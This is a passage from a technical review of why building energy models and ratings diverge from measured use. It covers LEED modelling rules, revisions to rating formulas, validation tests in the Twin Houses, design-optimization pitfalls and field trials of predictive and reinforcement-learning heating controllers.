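A team could therefore raise its score by understating the equipment. According to Frankel and Turner, LEED adopted its 25% rule to prevent this gaming. Under the rule, every team in the example would enter 25 units for equipment and report a saving of 25%. But a building whose equipment uses 75 units would use 125 in total, two thirds more than its model predicts. The team would also gain no points for choosing more efficient computers.

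The rule also led some modellers to invent loads. In *LEED+90.1 Process/Plug LoadsConundrum*, an online discussion among modellers, Sheffer (2010), who chaired the advisory group responsible for LEED's energy credits, explained that 25% was a typical share for an office and was meant to ensure that teams counted all energy uses. Sheffer wrote that nobody should add equipment that doesn't exist. Yet other participants described doing so to reach 25%, because they believed reviewers would reject a lower figure. Some left out the heat from this imaginary equipment so that it wouldn't overload the modelled cooling system. Another modeller worried that the rule, which was meant to prevent gaming, might now be causing it.

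These modellers entered false inputs to comply with what they thought was the rule, which shows how easily false inputs can be confused with permitted assumptions. Sheffer's firm, which reviewed LEED applications, treated a share of exactly 25% as a warning sign. LEEDuser's *LEED v2009* gives 25% of baseline energy cost as a default and allows a lower figure with documentation. Under the wording LEEDuser gives for a later version, teams are to model the energy they expect the equipment to use. This removes the distortion but again makes the score depend on the team's own estimate.

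### When the scoring rule changes

Ratings can also improve when nobody aims for a threshold or changes an input. The 2022 revision for non-domestic buildings in England and Wales, after which four in five reassessed premises got better ratings, worked through the formula itself. The rating compares a building's calculated emissions with those of a reference building:

rating = 50 × building's emissions / reference building's emissions

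A lower number is better, and band B ends at 50. The revision cut the carbon emissions assigned to each unit of grid electricity by about three quarters, from 0.519 kilograms to between 0.111 and 0.163 depending on the month. The figure for gas barely changed. The reference building's emissions also fell, which offset part of the gain.

To estimate the effect of the new rules, Melendez-Ramos and Vergara-Alert looked at premises whose certificates gave no sign of building work. In the 1,578 that used electric heating, the typical rating fell by 39%. A fall of that size would move premises rated 75, the bottom of band C, to 46, which is in band B. For gas-heated premises, which also use electricity for lighting and ventilation, the typical fall was 16%. Across the whole register, they estimate that about 95,000 premises are in band B or better only because of the new rules.

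Gas use per meter across the non-domestic sector changed by only 1% between 2021 and 2023, but the sample without recorded work is stronger evidence. Calculated emissions from its electrically heated premises fell to 23% of their earlier level, close to the 26% that the new electricity figure alone would imply. Some of the better ratings probably reflect retrofits, since the revision explained less than half of the gain for 42% of the premises that improved.

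France provides a cleaner example, because researchers can recalculate the same certificates under two rules. Until 2026, the French energy grade counted each unit of electricity as 2.3 units, and it now counts it as 1.9. An all-electric home that uses 150 kilowatt-hours per square metre went from 345 to 285, which moved its energy grade from F to E even though its electricity use didn't change. Chapusot and Mengus calculate that the new rule improved the label of 20% of the homes in their data.

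A new scoring rule also gives owners a new target. Among English and Welsh premises that switched from gas to electric heating, 46% reached band B, compared with 16% of those that stayed on gas. The register does not distinguish heat pumps from simple electric heaters, which use several times as much electricity for the same heat. An owner who installs simple heaters to reach band B makes a real change to the building and reports it accurately, but may save little energy.

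## Laboratory tests of energy models and computer experiments with design optimization

In retrofit programmes and rating schemes, errors in the energy model are mixed with errors in its inputs. Researchers can measure the inputs in an unoccupied test house and see how large the model's own errors are. They can also run a search algorithm on a computer to try thousands of designs and record each one, which is not possible with real buildings.

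### Comparing programs with one another

An inexpensive way to test an energy program is to compare it with other programs. In BESTEST, a set of test cases from an International Energy Agency project of the 1990s, developers enter the same simple building into several programs and compare the calculated heating and cooling. Related cases differ in features such as the mass of the walls or the direction the windows face. If a program agrees with the others when the windows face south but not when they face west, its developers should look for a mistake in the solar calculation. ASHRAE has made these tests part of its Standard 140.

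Such comparisons detect programming errors well, but they have no truth standard. In *Whole model empirical validation on a full-scale building*, Strachan, Svehla and colleagues (2016) repeat this criticism from earlier work. If every program overestimates the solar heat that reaches a room, their results will all agree, and rerunning a chosen design in a second program will not reveal the error.

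### Blind tests in the Twin Houses

Strachan and colleagues compared the predictions of simulation programs with measurements from the Twin Houses, two nearly identical houses in Holzkirchen, near Munich. In a preliminary test, the houses' total heating use differed by 0.5%. For two months in the summer of 2013, the houses stood empty while electric heaters followed a fixed schedule. The researchers first held the rooms at a constant temperature, then heated one room in random pulses of 1 to 90 hours, and later left the houses unheated for a week. The houses differed mainly in how the blinds on the south windows were used.

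Modelling teams received a detailed description of the houses and the measured weather. They had to predict the heating from known room temperatures, and the room temperatures from known heating. None of the 21 submissions came within 1°C of the measurements in every room and period, though two came close. A closer match would mean little, because air temperatures within the living room varied by 1 to 2°C with height.

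Four submissions were far off, probably because the teams made mistakes such as entering the wrong heating schedule. The teams were researchers and software companies modeling a simple, empty house, so mistakes may be more common in ordinary practice.

Even the best models did worse in the kitchen, because the description had left out an uninsulated ventilation duct. The researchers corrected the description and released the measurements. They let the teams fix mistakes but not tune their inputs to match the data. Most of the 14 submissions in this second round agreed well with the measurements, though some of the improvement may have come from teams having seen the measurements or from weaker teams dropping out. The exercise also exposed flaws in how two of the programs calculated heat radiation from the sky.

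One submission predicted the heating of each house fairly well but the difference between them poorly, so a good match for single buildings may not be enough for choosing between designs. It underestimated heating for the house with open blinds and overestimated it for the one with closed blinds. If the houses really need 100 and 110 units of heating and a model predicts 95 and 115, each prediction is within 5%, but the calculated benefit of open blinds is 20 units instead of 10. A designer who used this model to choose windows would overestimate how much heating sunlight saves.

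Raisch, Kersken and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world and simulated thermal data from 960 residential multi-zone buildings*, tested a model of the same houses, which now had heat pumps and underfloor heating. Electric devices gave off heat in place of occupants. Over 15 days in March 2025, the calculated heating energy differed from the measured total by 8.5% in one house and 6.9% in the other. The researchers deliberately did not tune the model to the measurements. They attribute the remaining error to simplifications in the model, sensor errors, local weather and air leakage.

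These errors are much smaller than the average gap of 34% that van Dronkelaar and colleagues found in finished non-domestic buildings. The comparison is rough because it sets two weeks in a test house against a year in an office, but it suggests that much of the usual gap comes from wrong inputs, faults and the way buildings are used rather than from the physics in the program. An error of 7 or 8% can still change which design a search selects if the error varies between designs and their energy use differs by only a few per cent.

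### Differences between modellers

In a commentary on the misuse of simulation, Donn points out that many papers since the 1980s have shown that the same program can give very different results when different people use it. The Twin Houses results fit this pattern, since no program was clearly better than the rest and user mistakes explained many of the largest errors.

In *Are modellers literate?* (2016), Imam, Coley and Walker tested whether modellers know which inputs matter. They asked 108 professionals to judge the importance of 21 common inputs, such as U-values and occupancy schedules, for the annual energy use of a real house. They then changed one input at a time in a model of the house and ranked the inputs by their effect. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.43, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The journal version, *The building performance gap* (2017), reports that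 a quarter of the modellers seemed to do worse than someone answering at random. Modellers with higher qualifications or long experience were no more accurate.

The result is less damning than it sounds because the modellers as a group did better than chance. If they had all guessed, about half would have done worse than the average guess. In practice, modellers can also change an input and see its effect instead of relying on memory. According to CIBSE Journal's *Energy modellers reject blame for performance gap*, practitioners considered it unfair to blame them for the whole gap. Coley suggests that part of the problem is a lack of feedback, because modellers rarely compare their results with the finished building.

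Differences between modellers matter most when rival teams compete on their calculated scores. Suppose five architects submit equally good designs, and each hires a different modeller. If modellers' results for the same design vary with a standard deviation of 10%, the lowest of the five predictions will be about 12% too low on average. If one modeller assesses all five designs, that person's habits affect every score similarly, so the winner's prediction should be less biased relative to the others.

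### How a design search works

In a design search, an algorithm takes over the comparison of options. Nguyen, Reiter and Rigo (2014), in *A review on simulation-based optimization methods applied to building performance analysis*, describe the usual procedure. The designer first chooses the variables, their limits and a score. For example, insulation may be 10 to 40 centimetres thick, and the score may be annual energy use. The computer then repeats a loop:

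1. The algorithm proposes a design.
2. The energy program simulates it, often for a whole year.
3. The computer calculates the score from the results.
4. The algorithm uses the score to propose the next design, until the score stops improving or the time runs out.

Algorithms differ mainly in the last step. A pattern search changes the variables in small steps and keeps a change if the score improves. A genetic algorithm, a common choice for buildings, keeps a population of designs, combines the better ones and adds random changes.

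Wetter (2004), in *Simulation-Based Building Energy Optimization*, cites calculated savings of 5 to 30% of annual energy use. Wetter estimates that a 15% saving in a 10,000-square-metre office building would be worth $30,000 a year and would pay for the extra work within the first year. These savings are model results, so they are weak evidence of how much energy the finished buildings would save.

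### Jumps in the score

A search can also miss the design that scores best in the model. An energy program solves many of its equations by repeated approximation and stops when the remaining error falls below a set tolerance. A slightly different design can make it stop one step earlier or later, which causes a small jump in the score unrelated to the design's performance.

Suppose an extra centimetre of insulation should reduce energy use from 100 units to 99.5, but a numerical jump adds 1 unit. The program then reports 100.5, so a pattern search rejects the improvement. If such a jump affects every small change, the search gets stuck, possibly far from the best design. Wetter and the mathematician Elijah Polak give an example with EnergyPlus in *A convergent optimization method using pattern search algorithms with adaptive precision simulation* (2003).

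Wetter found numerical errors of around 2% of the score in the version of EnergyPlus used at the time. Tightening the tolerance did not help because it made the program unstable. Wetter therefore wrote a new simulation program with smoother equations and had the search start with rough calculations, then make them more precise as it approached the optimum. This saved a lot of time because the roughest simulations ran about a hundred times faster than the most precise ones.

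Jamming is different from exploiting an error in the model. If a search stops at a design with a predicted energy use of 90 when 80 was possible, and the building uses 90, the owner has missed a saving but there is no performance gap. If the model predicts 80 because of an error and the building uses 95, there is a gap of 15. A second algorithm may reveal the missed saving, but only a better model or a meter can reveal the error. Nguyen and colleagues describe a study that simulated every possible combination of options and found that the search had come very close to the best one. This shows that the algorithm worked, but not that the energy model was accurate.

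Numerical jumps can also make a design look too good. If 1,000 designs were equally good and their errors were independent with an SD of 2%, the best score would be about 6.5% too low. Neighbouring designs probably share some of their numerical error, which would reduce this bias, and rerunning the best-scoring design more precisely should remove most of the bias.

Near-ties are common in these searches. In one study reviewed by Nguyen and colleagues, most of the solutions a genetic algorithm found were within 2.5% of the best score, and many different designs had the same score. Small model errors can then determine which design ranks first, though the owner loses little if the designs really are about equally good.

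### Scarce direct evidence and an unlikely window

It is hard to find a published case in which an algorithm chose a building design that a measurement or a clearly better model then showed to be worse than the alternatives. This is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because few researchers have looked for them. Nguyen and colleagues found no standard rule for checking whether optimized designs are reliable. Researchers often evaluate the chosen design with the same program used to select it.

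Sometimes the chosen design reveals a problem. In *Towards climate robust buildings*, Moazami, Carlucci and colleagues (2019) used a genetic algorithm to search for a building in Geneva that would use little energy in both typical and extreme weather. The algorithm evaluated 1,620 designs, and the selected design had windows that let in 69% of visible light but only 10% of the sun's heat. Visible light carries almost half of the sun's energy, so a clear window that lets in 69% of the light would normally admit at least 30% of the heat.

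The search could choose this combination because it treated the two properties as separate variables. A darker window can keep out 90% of the heat, but the occupants would need more electric light. The low heat gain matters because the same study found heat gain to be one of the strongest influences on how much energy use varied with the weather. The selected walls also had more than ten times the thermal resistance of walls that just met the code. With ordinary insulation, they would be about 1.3 metres thick.

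The study was meant to demonstrate a method, and nobody has built this design. It is still a fairly clear example of an optimizer moving into a region where the model no longer describes buildings people can buy. A simple rule linking light and heat would have excluded the window, but someone would have had to think of it before the search began.

### Robust optimization

Moazami and colleagues used robust optimization, a method for finding designs that perform well under many conditions, not only the expected ones. They simulated each design with weather files for a typical year, an extremely cold year and an extremely warm year, and searched for designs that reduced both the average energy use and its variation. In a separate step, they used the same approach to optimize the daily settings for heating, cooling and shading.

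They then tested the results with 74 weather files, at least 71 of which had played no part in the search. Primary energy use, in kilowatt-hours per square metre, was as follows:

| Building | Average | SD | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the 2016 code | 263.4 | 5.8 | 284.0 |
| Optimized controls only | 239.4 | 4.6 | 257.1 |
| Optimized envelope only | 246.7 | 2.1 | 254.6 |
| Both | 225.5 | 1.1 | 228.9 |

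The combined design used 14% less energy on average than the code-compliant one, and its energy use varied much less. Optimizing with three weather files was apparently enough for the design to perform well with the other 71. However, all 74 simulations included the unlikely window, so this test could not show that it was unlikely.

Robustness usually reduces nominal performance, meaning performance under the expected conditions. The results from Geneva do not show by how much, because Moazami and colleagues compared their designs with a code-compliant building and not with the best design for typical weather. In the table, the building with the optimized envelope used 3% more energy on average than the one with optimized controls, but 1% less in the worst case. This comparison only hints at the size of the reduction, because the two searches changed different things.

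The same method can account for uncertain occupant behaviour if the search scores each design under several behaviour patterns. In the earlier example, a larger south-facing window reduces heating by 4 units if the shades stay open but increases it by 1 unit if the occupants block half of the added sunshine. If both cases are equally likely, the larger window saves 1.5 units on average, so a search for the lowest average heating would choose it. A search for the lowest worst-case heating would reject it, and a household that keeps its shades open would then miss the 4-unit saving.

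Designers therefore have to decide how much protection they want, which depends on who bears the risk. A landlord with a thousand flats may care most about the average, while a family that can barely pay its heating bill may prefer to avoid the worst case.

### Surrogate models

Simulating a year of energy use in a large building takes minutes, and a search for the best design may need thousands of simulations. Researchers therefore often train a surrogate, a statistical model that approximates the energy program's results almost instantly. They run the full program on a sample of designs, fit the surrogate to the results and use it in the search. The surrogate's predictions contain the energy program's errors as well as errors from the approximation.

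The added errors are likely to be largest where the surrogate has little data. Suppose a surrogate is trained on walls with 10 and 20 centimetres of insulation. If heat loss is inversely proportional to thickness, their U-values might be 0.4 and 0.2. A straight line through these two points reaches zero at 30 centimetres, where the true value would be 0.13. A search for low heat loss would select the thickest wall, which the surrogate predicts would lose no heat. Real surrogates use more data and more flexible curves, but they have the same problem at the edge of their data.

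Eisenhower, Fonoberov and Mezić (2012), in *Uncertainty-Weighted Meta-Model Optimization in Building Energy Models*, explain why corners, the combinations in which every variable is at its upper or lower limit, are a particular problem. With 20 variables there are 2^20 corners, or about a million. The researchers ran 5,000 EnergyPlus simulations of a large office building in Las Vegas, so their surrogates' training data could have included points near only a tiny fraction of the corners. Yet the search set most of the influential variables at or very near their limits.

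Values at the limit can be correct. A higher thermostat setting for cooling saves energy, for example, so it makes sense for the search to choose the highest one allowed. It is harder to explain why the search set water use in the afternoon and evening to its lowest permitted value with one version of the surrogate and to its highest with three others. Water use probably had little effect on the score, so small errors in the surrogates may have decided its value. A designer should not read such a list as advice on each variable.

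Another problem is that the list includes water use, which occupants largely determine. The researchers had removed occupancy from the variables because a building with fewer people would use less energy but would also be less useful. With hundreds of variables, however, it is easy to leave in an assumption that the designer cannot change.

Eisenhower and colleagues put the chosen values back into EnergyPlus for the final result, rather than relying on the surrogate. EnergyPlus calculated a saving of about 10% and better comfort, so the surrogate's errors did not prevent the search from finding a design that was better in EnergyPlus.

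In *Informing Building Retrofits Using Surrogates of Physics-Based Simulation Models*, Qiblawi, Markarian and colleagues (2024) compared four search algorithms on a surrogate model of a Canadian office building. They judged the algorithms by the surrogate's predictions and did not report rerunning the chosen retrofits in the full simulation program. The best algorithm found 290 of the 392 designs that no other design beat on electricity, gas and comfort together. This shows which algorithm searched the surrogate best, but not whether the retrofits would perform as predicted.

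The surrogate had an R² of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect fit) on data held back from training, but this may not show how well it predicts new designs. The researchers randomly split 876,000 hourly records, the equivalent of 100 simulated years, into training and test data. If they split them by hour, as their description suggests, most test hours came from designs that were also in the training data, so the test measured how well the surrogate fills in missing hours. Testing it on new designs would require holding back whole simulations, preferably including some near the limits where the search is likely to end up.

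Another risk is that a surrogate will score an impossible design, because nothing in its formula rules out impossible inputs. In the same paper, the search range for the fraction of the sun's heat that a window lets in is 0.79 to 1.69, although a fraction cannot exceed 1. This is probably a misprint, because the paper gives the same range for a U-value, but a surrogate would still return a score for a window with a value above 1.

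### Penalties for uncertainty

Some surrogates also estimate how uncertain each prediction is. The search can then add a penalty for uncertainty to the score:

penalized score = predicted energy use + k × SD of the prediction

The designer chooses the penalty factor k. Suppose the surrogate predicts 60 units for design A with an SD of 15, and 66 units for design B with an SD of 3. Without a penalty, the search picks A. With k = 1, the scores are 75 and 69, so it picks B. If both predictions are right, B uses 6 units, or 10%, more than A.

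If similar designs use 80 units on average, with a standard deviation of 10, shrinkage corrects the estimates to about 74 units for A and 67 for B, which is a reason to choose B. With a penalty factor below 0.5, the search in this example would still choose A.

Published examples for buildings that report both the benefits and drawbacks of such a penalty are hard to find. Eisenhower and colleagues optimized each surrogate 50 times with randomly varied weights for energy and comfort. They call their method "uncertainty-weighted", but the random weights produce varied candidates for the rerun in EnergyPlus and do not keep the search away from regions with little data.

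When the full program is available, it is often better to simulate a doubtful design than to penalize it. One simulation of the office in Las Vegas took about three minutes, so checking even a hundred final candidates one after another would take about five hours. Wetter describes a method that builds such checks into the search. The algorithm searches the surrogate until it finds no further improvement, runs the full simulation on new designs, adds the results to the surrogate's data and searches again. Mathematicians have proved that this leads to a local optimum of the full model, meaning that no small change would improve the design. However, the proof requires a smooth and exact score, which EnergyPlus did not provide.

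Another comparison by Eisenhower and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, found that optimizing with a surrogate model gave nearly the same results as optimizing with EnergyPlus directly. The surrogate therefore added little error for the building studied. Errors in EnergyPlus would have affected both optimizations, so only measurements in a real building could have revealed them.

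## Field trials of heating and cooling controllers designed on models

Researchers can test a controller against metered energy use much sooner than they can test a building design. They can install new control software in an existing building and, within weeks, compare the building's energy use with its use under the old controller. These field trials provide some of the most direct evidence of how a policy optimized on a model performs in a real building.

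### How controllers use a model

Most heating and cooling equipment has a simple controller that reacts to the current temperature. In *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) attribute the popularity of the most common industrial type to its simplicity, robustness and low cost. (HVAC is heating, ventilation and air conditioning.) But such controllers don't plan ahead, which is a drawback with systems that respond slowly, such as underfloor heating.

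Model predictive control (MPC) does plan ahead. At each step, often every hour or less, the controller goes through a loop:

1. It measures the indoor temperature and obtains a weather forecast.
2. It uses a model to predict the temperature and energy use under different heating plans, often for the next day.
3. It picks the plan with the lowest total cost, including a penalty for discomfort.
4. It carries out the first step of the plan and starts again with new measurements.

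The model can be much simpler than EnergyPlus. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, describe a whole house with one equation:

C × rate of change of T = (Tm − T) / Rm + (Tout − T) / Rout + heating + other gains

Here T is the indoor temperature, Tm the temperature of the heavy parts of the building and Tout the outdoor temperature. Rm and Rout are resistances to heat flow, and C is the heat the house absorbs per degree of warming. The researchers estimated C at 6.5 kilowatt-hours per degree, so one extra kilowatt of heat for an hour would warm the house by about 0.15°C.

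With RL, most of the calculation takes place before the controller reaches the building. Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2024), in *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*, trained a policy to operate the cooling valve of a Swiss office. Every five simulated minutes, the policy received data such as the room temperature and weather forecast and chose how far to open the valve. The simulator calculated the new temperature, and the training program calculated a reward. Apart from a scaling factor, the reward during working hours was:

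reward = −(2.1 × cooling energy in kWh + (degrees outside the range of 22 to 24°C)²)

The policy therefore received about the same penalty for using 0.48 kilowatt-hours as for letting the room get 1°C too warm. Each policy trained on the same 91-day summer 30 times, making almost 800,000 decisions in total.

Both methods can act on a model's errors. Suppose the model predicts that a heat pump warms a house by 1°C an hour, but it actually warms it by 0.5°C. The house is at 18°C and the occupants want 20°C at 6 a.m., so the MPC controller starts heating at 4 a.m. An hour later it measures 18.5°C instead of the predicted 19°C. The heat pump is already at full power, so the house reaches only 19°C by 6 a.m. The measurement corrects the temperature the controller plans from but not its model, so it starts too late again the next morning. A policy trained in a simulator with this error would also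 learn to start too late.

Choosing between plans can amplify a model's errors, because the controller will favour plans that rely on whatever the model overestimates, such as the warmth from afternoon sun. Reinforcement learning (RL) may exploit such errors more thoroughly than model predictive control because it tries so many actions in the same simulator. Still, an RL policy also receives the measured temperature at each step, so it can respond when the real room gets too cold.

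### Simulator-trained controllers in real buildings

Few RL controllers have been tested in real buildings. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, counted 654 papers on RL for heating and cooling, of which only 16 describe field tests. They also cite an earlier review by Wang and Hong, in which about 11% of 77 studies were done in real buildings. Cost is one obstacle. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that installing their RL controller in another house would take six engineer-days and their MPC controller nine, and that one day's work can cost as much as several years of energy savings.

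The published trials may also be a favourable sample, since researchers have more reason to install a controller that did well in simulation and to publish a trial that succeeded.

Silvestri and colleagues report results from both the simulator and the building. They fitted four simple thermal models to two weeks of data from the office and tested them on another week. The most complex model fitted the two weeks best, with a typical error of 0.30°C, but a simpler one had a smaller error in the test week (0.59°C against 0.62°C). They used the simpler model to train 30 policies with different settings and chose among them by simulated energy use and comfort.

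The chosen policy then ran in the real office, where the researchers compared it with the rule-based controller that had offered the best compromise in simulation:

| | Cooling compared with the rule-based controller | Temperature violations |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated summer | 15% lower | About 25% lower |
| Office, first policy | 9% lower | 69% lower |
| Office, second policy | Higher | 68% lower |

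The researchers trained the second policy after the building's operators lowered the temperature of the cooling water, which made the system more powerful. Temperature violations are the number of degrees by which the room was outside the range during working hours, added up over time.

The energy saving was smaller in the building than in the simulator, as the optimizer's curse would predict, but the improvement in comfort was larger. The comparison is too weak to show that selection caused either difference. The rule-based controller ran for only six days, and the researchers adjusted each day's results for weather with a rough formula. On a day with average temperature but half the average sunshine, for example, the formula doubles the measured cooling, so a few cloudy days in such a short baseline could change the result considerably.

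*How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (Columbia University's Building Energy Research Laboratory, 2025) reports a test that deliberately varied the model's errors. Researchers trained RL policies on four EnergyPlus models of the same test house, with heat loss coefficients that differed from one another by roughly 30%. The policies learned different strategies, but each kept the real house within 1°C of the desired temperature, even though the house stored more heat than it did in any of the models.

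This is good evidence that a controller can hold a temperature even when it was designed on a wrong model. If the room is too cold, the thermometer shows it within minutes and the controller can add heat, but no similar measurement shows that another strategy would have used 10% less energy. The researchers note that accuracy may matter more when a controller has to shift its energy use to cheaper hours.

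A recent trial in an occupied home had a similar result. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a digital twin (a simulation of that house) and installed the best one without further training. The policy adjusted the heat pump's water temperature and the underfloor valves, and kept the rooms within the comfort limits.

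### One month per controller in an occupied house

Mulayim and colleagues compared MPC and RL in the same detached 1920s house in West Lafayette, Indiana. An electric heat pump warms the house, with a less efficient electric heater as backup. Each controller ran for about a month and adjusted the thermostat setting every hour. The researchers compared the house's energy use under each controller with its use on 65 days when the thermostat followed the occupants' schedule.

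Adjusted for outdoor temperature, the estimated savings in heating electricity were 18.1% for MPC (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 30.9%) and 20.9% for RL (2.6 to 38.3%). The difference between the two could easily be due to chance. After exclusions, each estimate rests on 23 days, and the RL trial took place two years after the others.

The RL controller also kept the house cooler. The average indoor temperature was 19.9°C under the ordinary thermostat, 19.1°C under MPC and 18.3°C under RL, while the occupants' schedule averaged 19.5°C. To remove this effect, the researchers repeated the analysis using the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. The savings fell to 11.3% for MPC and 8.0% for RL.

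Their fitted lines make it possible to estimate how much of the saving came from cooler rooms. For a day at 0°C outdoors, using each controller's average indoor temperature, the electricity use would be:

| | Thermostat | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the controller's own indoor temperature | 51.6 kWh | 42.2 kWh | 40.0 kWh |
| If the house had stayed at 19.9°C | 51.6 kWh | 45.8 kWh | 47.5 kWh |

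By this rough estimate, RL saved 11.6 kilowatt-hours, of which 7.5 came from keeping the house cooler and 4.1 from running the equipment better. MPC saved 9.4 kilowatt-hours, of which 3.6 came from keeping the house cooler. Some of the savings from running the equipment better probably came from using the backup heater less. On one cold day, the heater came on three times under the ordinary thermostat but once under each of the new controllers.

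Lower temperatures reduce metered energy use, but the savings percentage doesn't account for the lost comfort. The occupants reported discomfort three times during the RL trial. A standard formula estimated that 14% of people would be dissatisfied with the temperatures under RL, compared with 10% under MPC and 7% under the thermostat. Practitioners usually accept up to 10%.

Both controllers put a price on discomfort, but they set it differently. Every 12 hours, the MPC controller searched for the lowest price that would keep predicted dissatisfaction below 10%, then scaled it up for the day and down for the night. The RL controller used a fixed price of $3 per degree per hour, which the researchers chose by hand after some simulations. The cooler house may therefore reflect that choice as much as any general difference between RL and MPC.

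Even the occupants' own schedule was an imperfect measure of comfort. Two of the three complaints came when the house was at 18°C, the temperature scheduled for that time, so a controller that followed the schedule perfectly could have drawn the same complaints.

This RL controller did not learn in a building simulator. It learned a simple thermal model and an initial policy from a month of records of the existing thermostat, then updated both from new measurements, usually once a day. Mulayim and colleagues list four earlier RL trials in residential settings, three of which did use simulators:

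| Trial | Days | Training | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven, 2016 | 3 | In the real room, without a simulator | Better use of solar power |
| Knoxville, 2020 | 5 | Simple thermal simulator | 11–21% lower cost than a simulated baseline |
| Dübendorf, 2022 | 5 | Neural network simulator | 27% less energy than a measured baseline |
| Dübendorf, 2025 | 30 | Neural network simulator with physical constraints | 26–32% less energy than a measured baseline |
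| West Lafayette | 30 | Historical data, without a building simulator | 20.9% less energy than a measured baseline |

The simulator-trained controllers in Dübendorf had the largest reported savings, so the table gives no evidence that training in a simulator leads to failure. But the buildings, equipment and baselines differ too much to rank the training methods. Researchers would also need each simulator's predicted saving to measure any shortfall.

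Models learned from real data can also be wrong. During the trial in Indiana, the learned effect of sunshine became negative, as if sunlight cooled the house. Mulayim and colleagues suggest this happened because the data contained little variation in indoor temperature and the thermostat often did not follow the controller's plans accurately. The thermostat used its own sensor and tended to stop the heating early, so the system consumed less energy than planned, which may also have helped keep the house cool.

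The controller saved energy despite its wrong solar term. A model can be wrong about the sun but accurate enough about the backup heater, which was expensive to run and worth avoiding. Conversely, some of the training settings Mulayim and colleagues tried produced models that predicted temperatures more accurately but seemed to underestimate the effect of the heating. They rejected those settings because a controller needs to predict the effects of its own actions.

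### How test methods affect reported savings

Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed 206 field tests of MPC and RL from 104 papers and compared the average energy savings under different test methods. They gave longer tests more weight:

| Test method | Homes | Commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Measured baseline | 23% | 17% |
| Simulated baseline | 34% | 23% |
| Whole building | 23% | 13% |
| Part of a building | 25% | 27% |
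| At least seven days | 22% | 15% |
| Less than seven days | 57% | 41% |

In all these tests, the new controller ran in a real building, but in tests with a simulated baseline, researchers used a model to calculate how much energy the old controller would have used. Suppose the old controller would have used 100 units and the new one uses 85, a saving of 15%. If the model overestimates the old controller's use by 10%, the apparent saving is 25 out of 110, or 23%.

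An unbiased model would underestimate the baseline as often as it overestimated it. Khabbazi and colleagues suggest that researchers may unconsciously tune their models towards a result that is easier to publish. If so, the researchers are themselves acting as optimizers, with the reported saving as their score. The evidence for this is thin, though, because the figure of 34% comes from only four tests and the reviewers considered the samples too small for a statistical test.

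Short tests can mislead because buildings store heat. A new controller may take over a warm house and let it cool for three days. The walls release heat during the test, and the old controller has to warm them up afterwards. The researchers count the energy saved but not the energy used for reheating. Over a month, this error becomes small. The averages for short tests also come from only four tests in homes and four in commercial buildings.

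Only 29% of the papers reported tests that used a measured baseline, controlled a whole building or a large part of one, and ran for at least a week. In those tests, energy savings averaged 22% in homes and 15% in commercial buildings, and cost savings averaged 16% and 13%.

These field savings are no smaller than typical results from simulations. An earlier review by Mason and Grijalva, which Khabbazi and colleagues summarize, covered mostly simulation studies and found savings of around 10% for RL in heating and cooling. Simulators may still be over-optimistic, because the old controllers in the field tests may have been poorly set, which would leave more to save, and unsuccessful trials may have gone unpublished. A fair test would compare the predicted and measured savings of the same controller in the same building.

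### Heat from the room next door

Savings in the review were 27% when controllers ran part of a commercial building and 13% when they ran all of it. This is the review's most reliable difference, and a gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.004). *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) explains it with a theorem about heat flow between rooms.

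Take a building with two heated zones, where a new controller operates only the first and the second stays at its usual temperature. Each degree of temperature difference drives 45 watts through the first zone's outside walls and 90 watts through the inside walls between the zones. If the controller lowers the first zone by 1°C, three things happen:

- The first zone's heating supplies 135 watts less.
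- The second zone's heating supplies 90 watts more, to replace the heat that now flows into the first zone.
- The building as a whole saves 45 watts, the reduction in heat loss to the outdoors.

Someone who measures only the first zone would report three times the true saving. If the price of heat is the same in both zones and changes slowly, the theorem gives:

overestimate / true saving = heat flow per degree to the next zone / heat flow per degree to the outdoors

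In the example this is 90 / 45, or 200%. The ratio doesn't depend on the weather or on how far the controller lowers the temperature. Better insulation on the outside walls increases the ratio, because less of the apparent saving then comes from a real reduction in heat loss.

Khabbazi and Kircher simulated this building during five cold days in Indiana, with electricity prices that varied over the day. The controller could lower the first zone's temperature by 1°C while the occupants were at home and awake, and by 2°C otherwise:

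| | Usual control | New controller in zone 1 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone 1 | $10.17 | $8.34 | $1.83 |
| Zone 2 | $30.49 | $31.70 | −$1.21 |
| Whole building | $40.66 | $40.04 | $0.62 |

The apparent saving was 18% of the first zone's heating cost, but the building's total cost fell by only 1.5%. The overestimate was 195% of the true saving, close to the 200% that the formula predicts for slowly changing prices.

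For a room in the middle of a building, with no direct contact with the outdoors, all the apparent savings are fictitious, because any heat that its own heating no longer supplies has to come from the neighbouring rooms. The one exception in the full formula is when prices change quickly. The room can then store heat in cheap hours and use it in expensive ones, which saves money but not heat.

The theorem assumes that neighbouring rooms stay at the same temperature with or without the new controller. If they cooled down too, their heating would not have to replace all the lost heat. The theorem also assumes that heat flow is proportional to temperature difference and that costs are proportional to heat, so it doesn't cover savings from lower peak demand. Khabbazi and Kircher have not yet tested it in a real building.

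Of the 80 papers on commercial buildings in the earlier review, 46 tested a controller in only part of a building, and none of these explicitly corrected the savings for heat from neighbouring rooms. Researchers had noticed the problem by the early 1990s, and in 2002 one team dealt with it by extending its controller to the whole building. If heat from neighbouring rooms explained the entire difference between 27% and 13%, the average partial test would have overestimated savings by about 100%. The formula gives that result when a controlled area exchanges as much heat with its neighbours as with the outdoors, which is plausible for part of an office floor. But partial tests may also differ from whole-building tests in other ways, such as how well the old controller worked.

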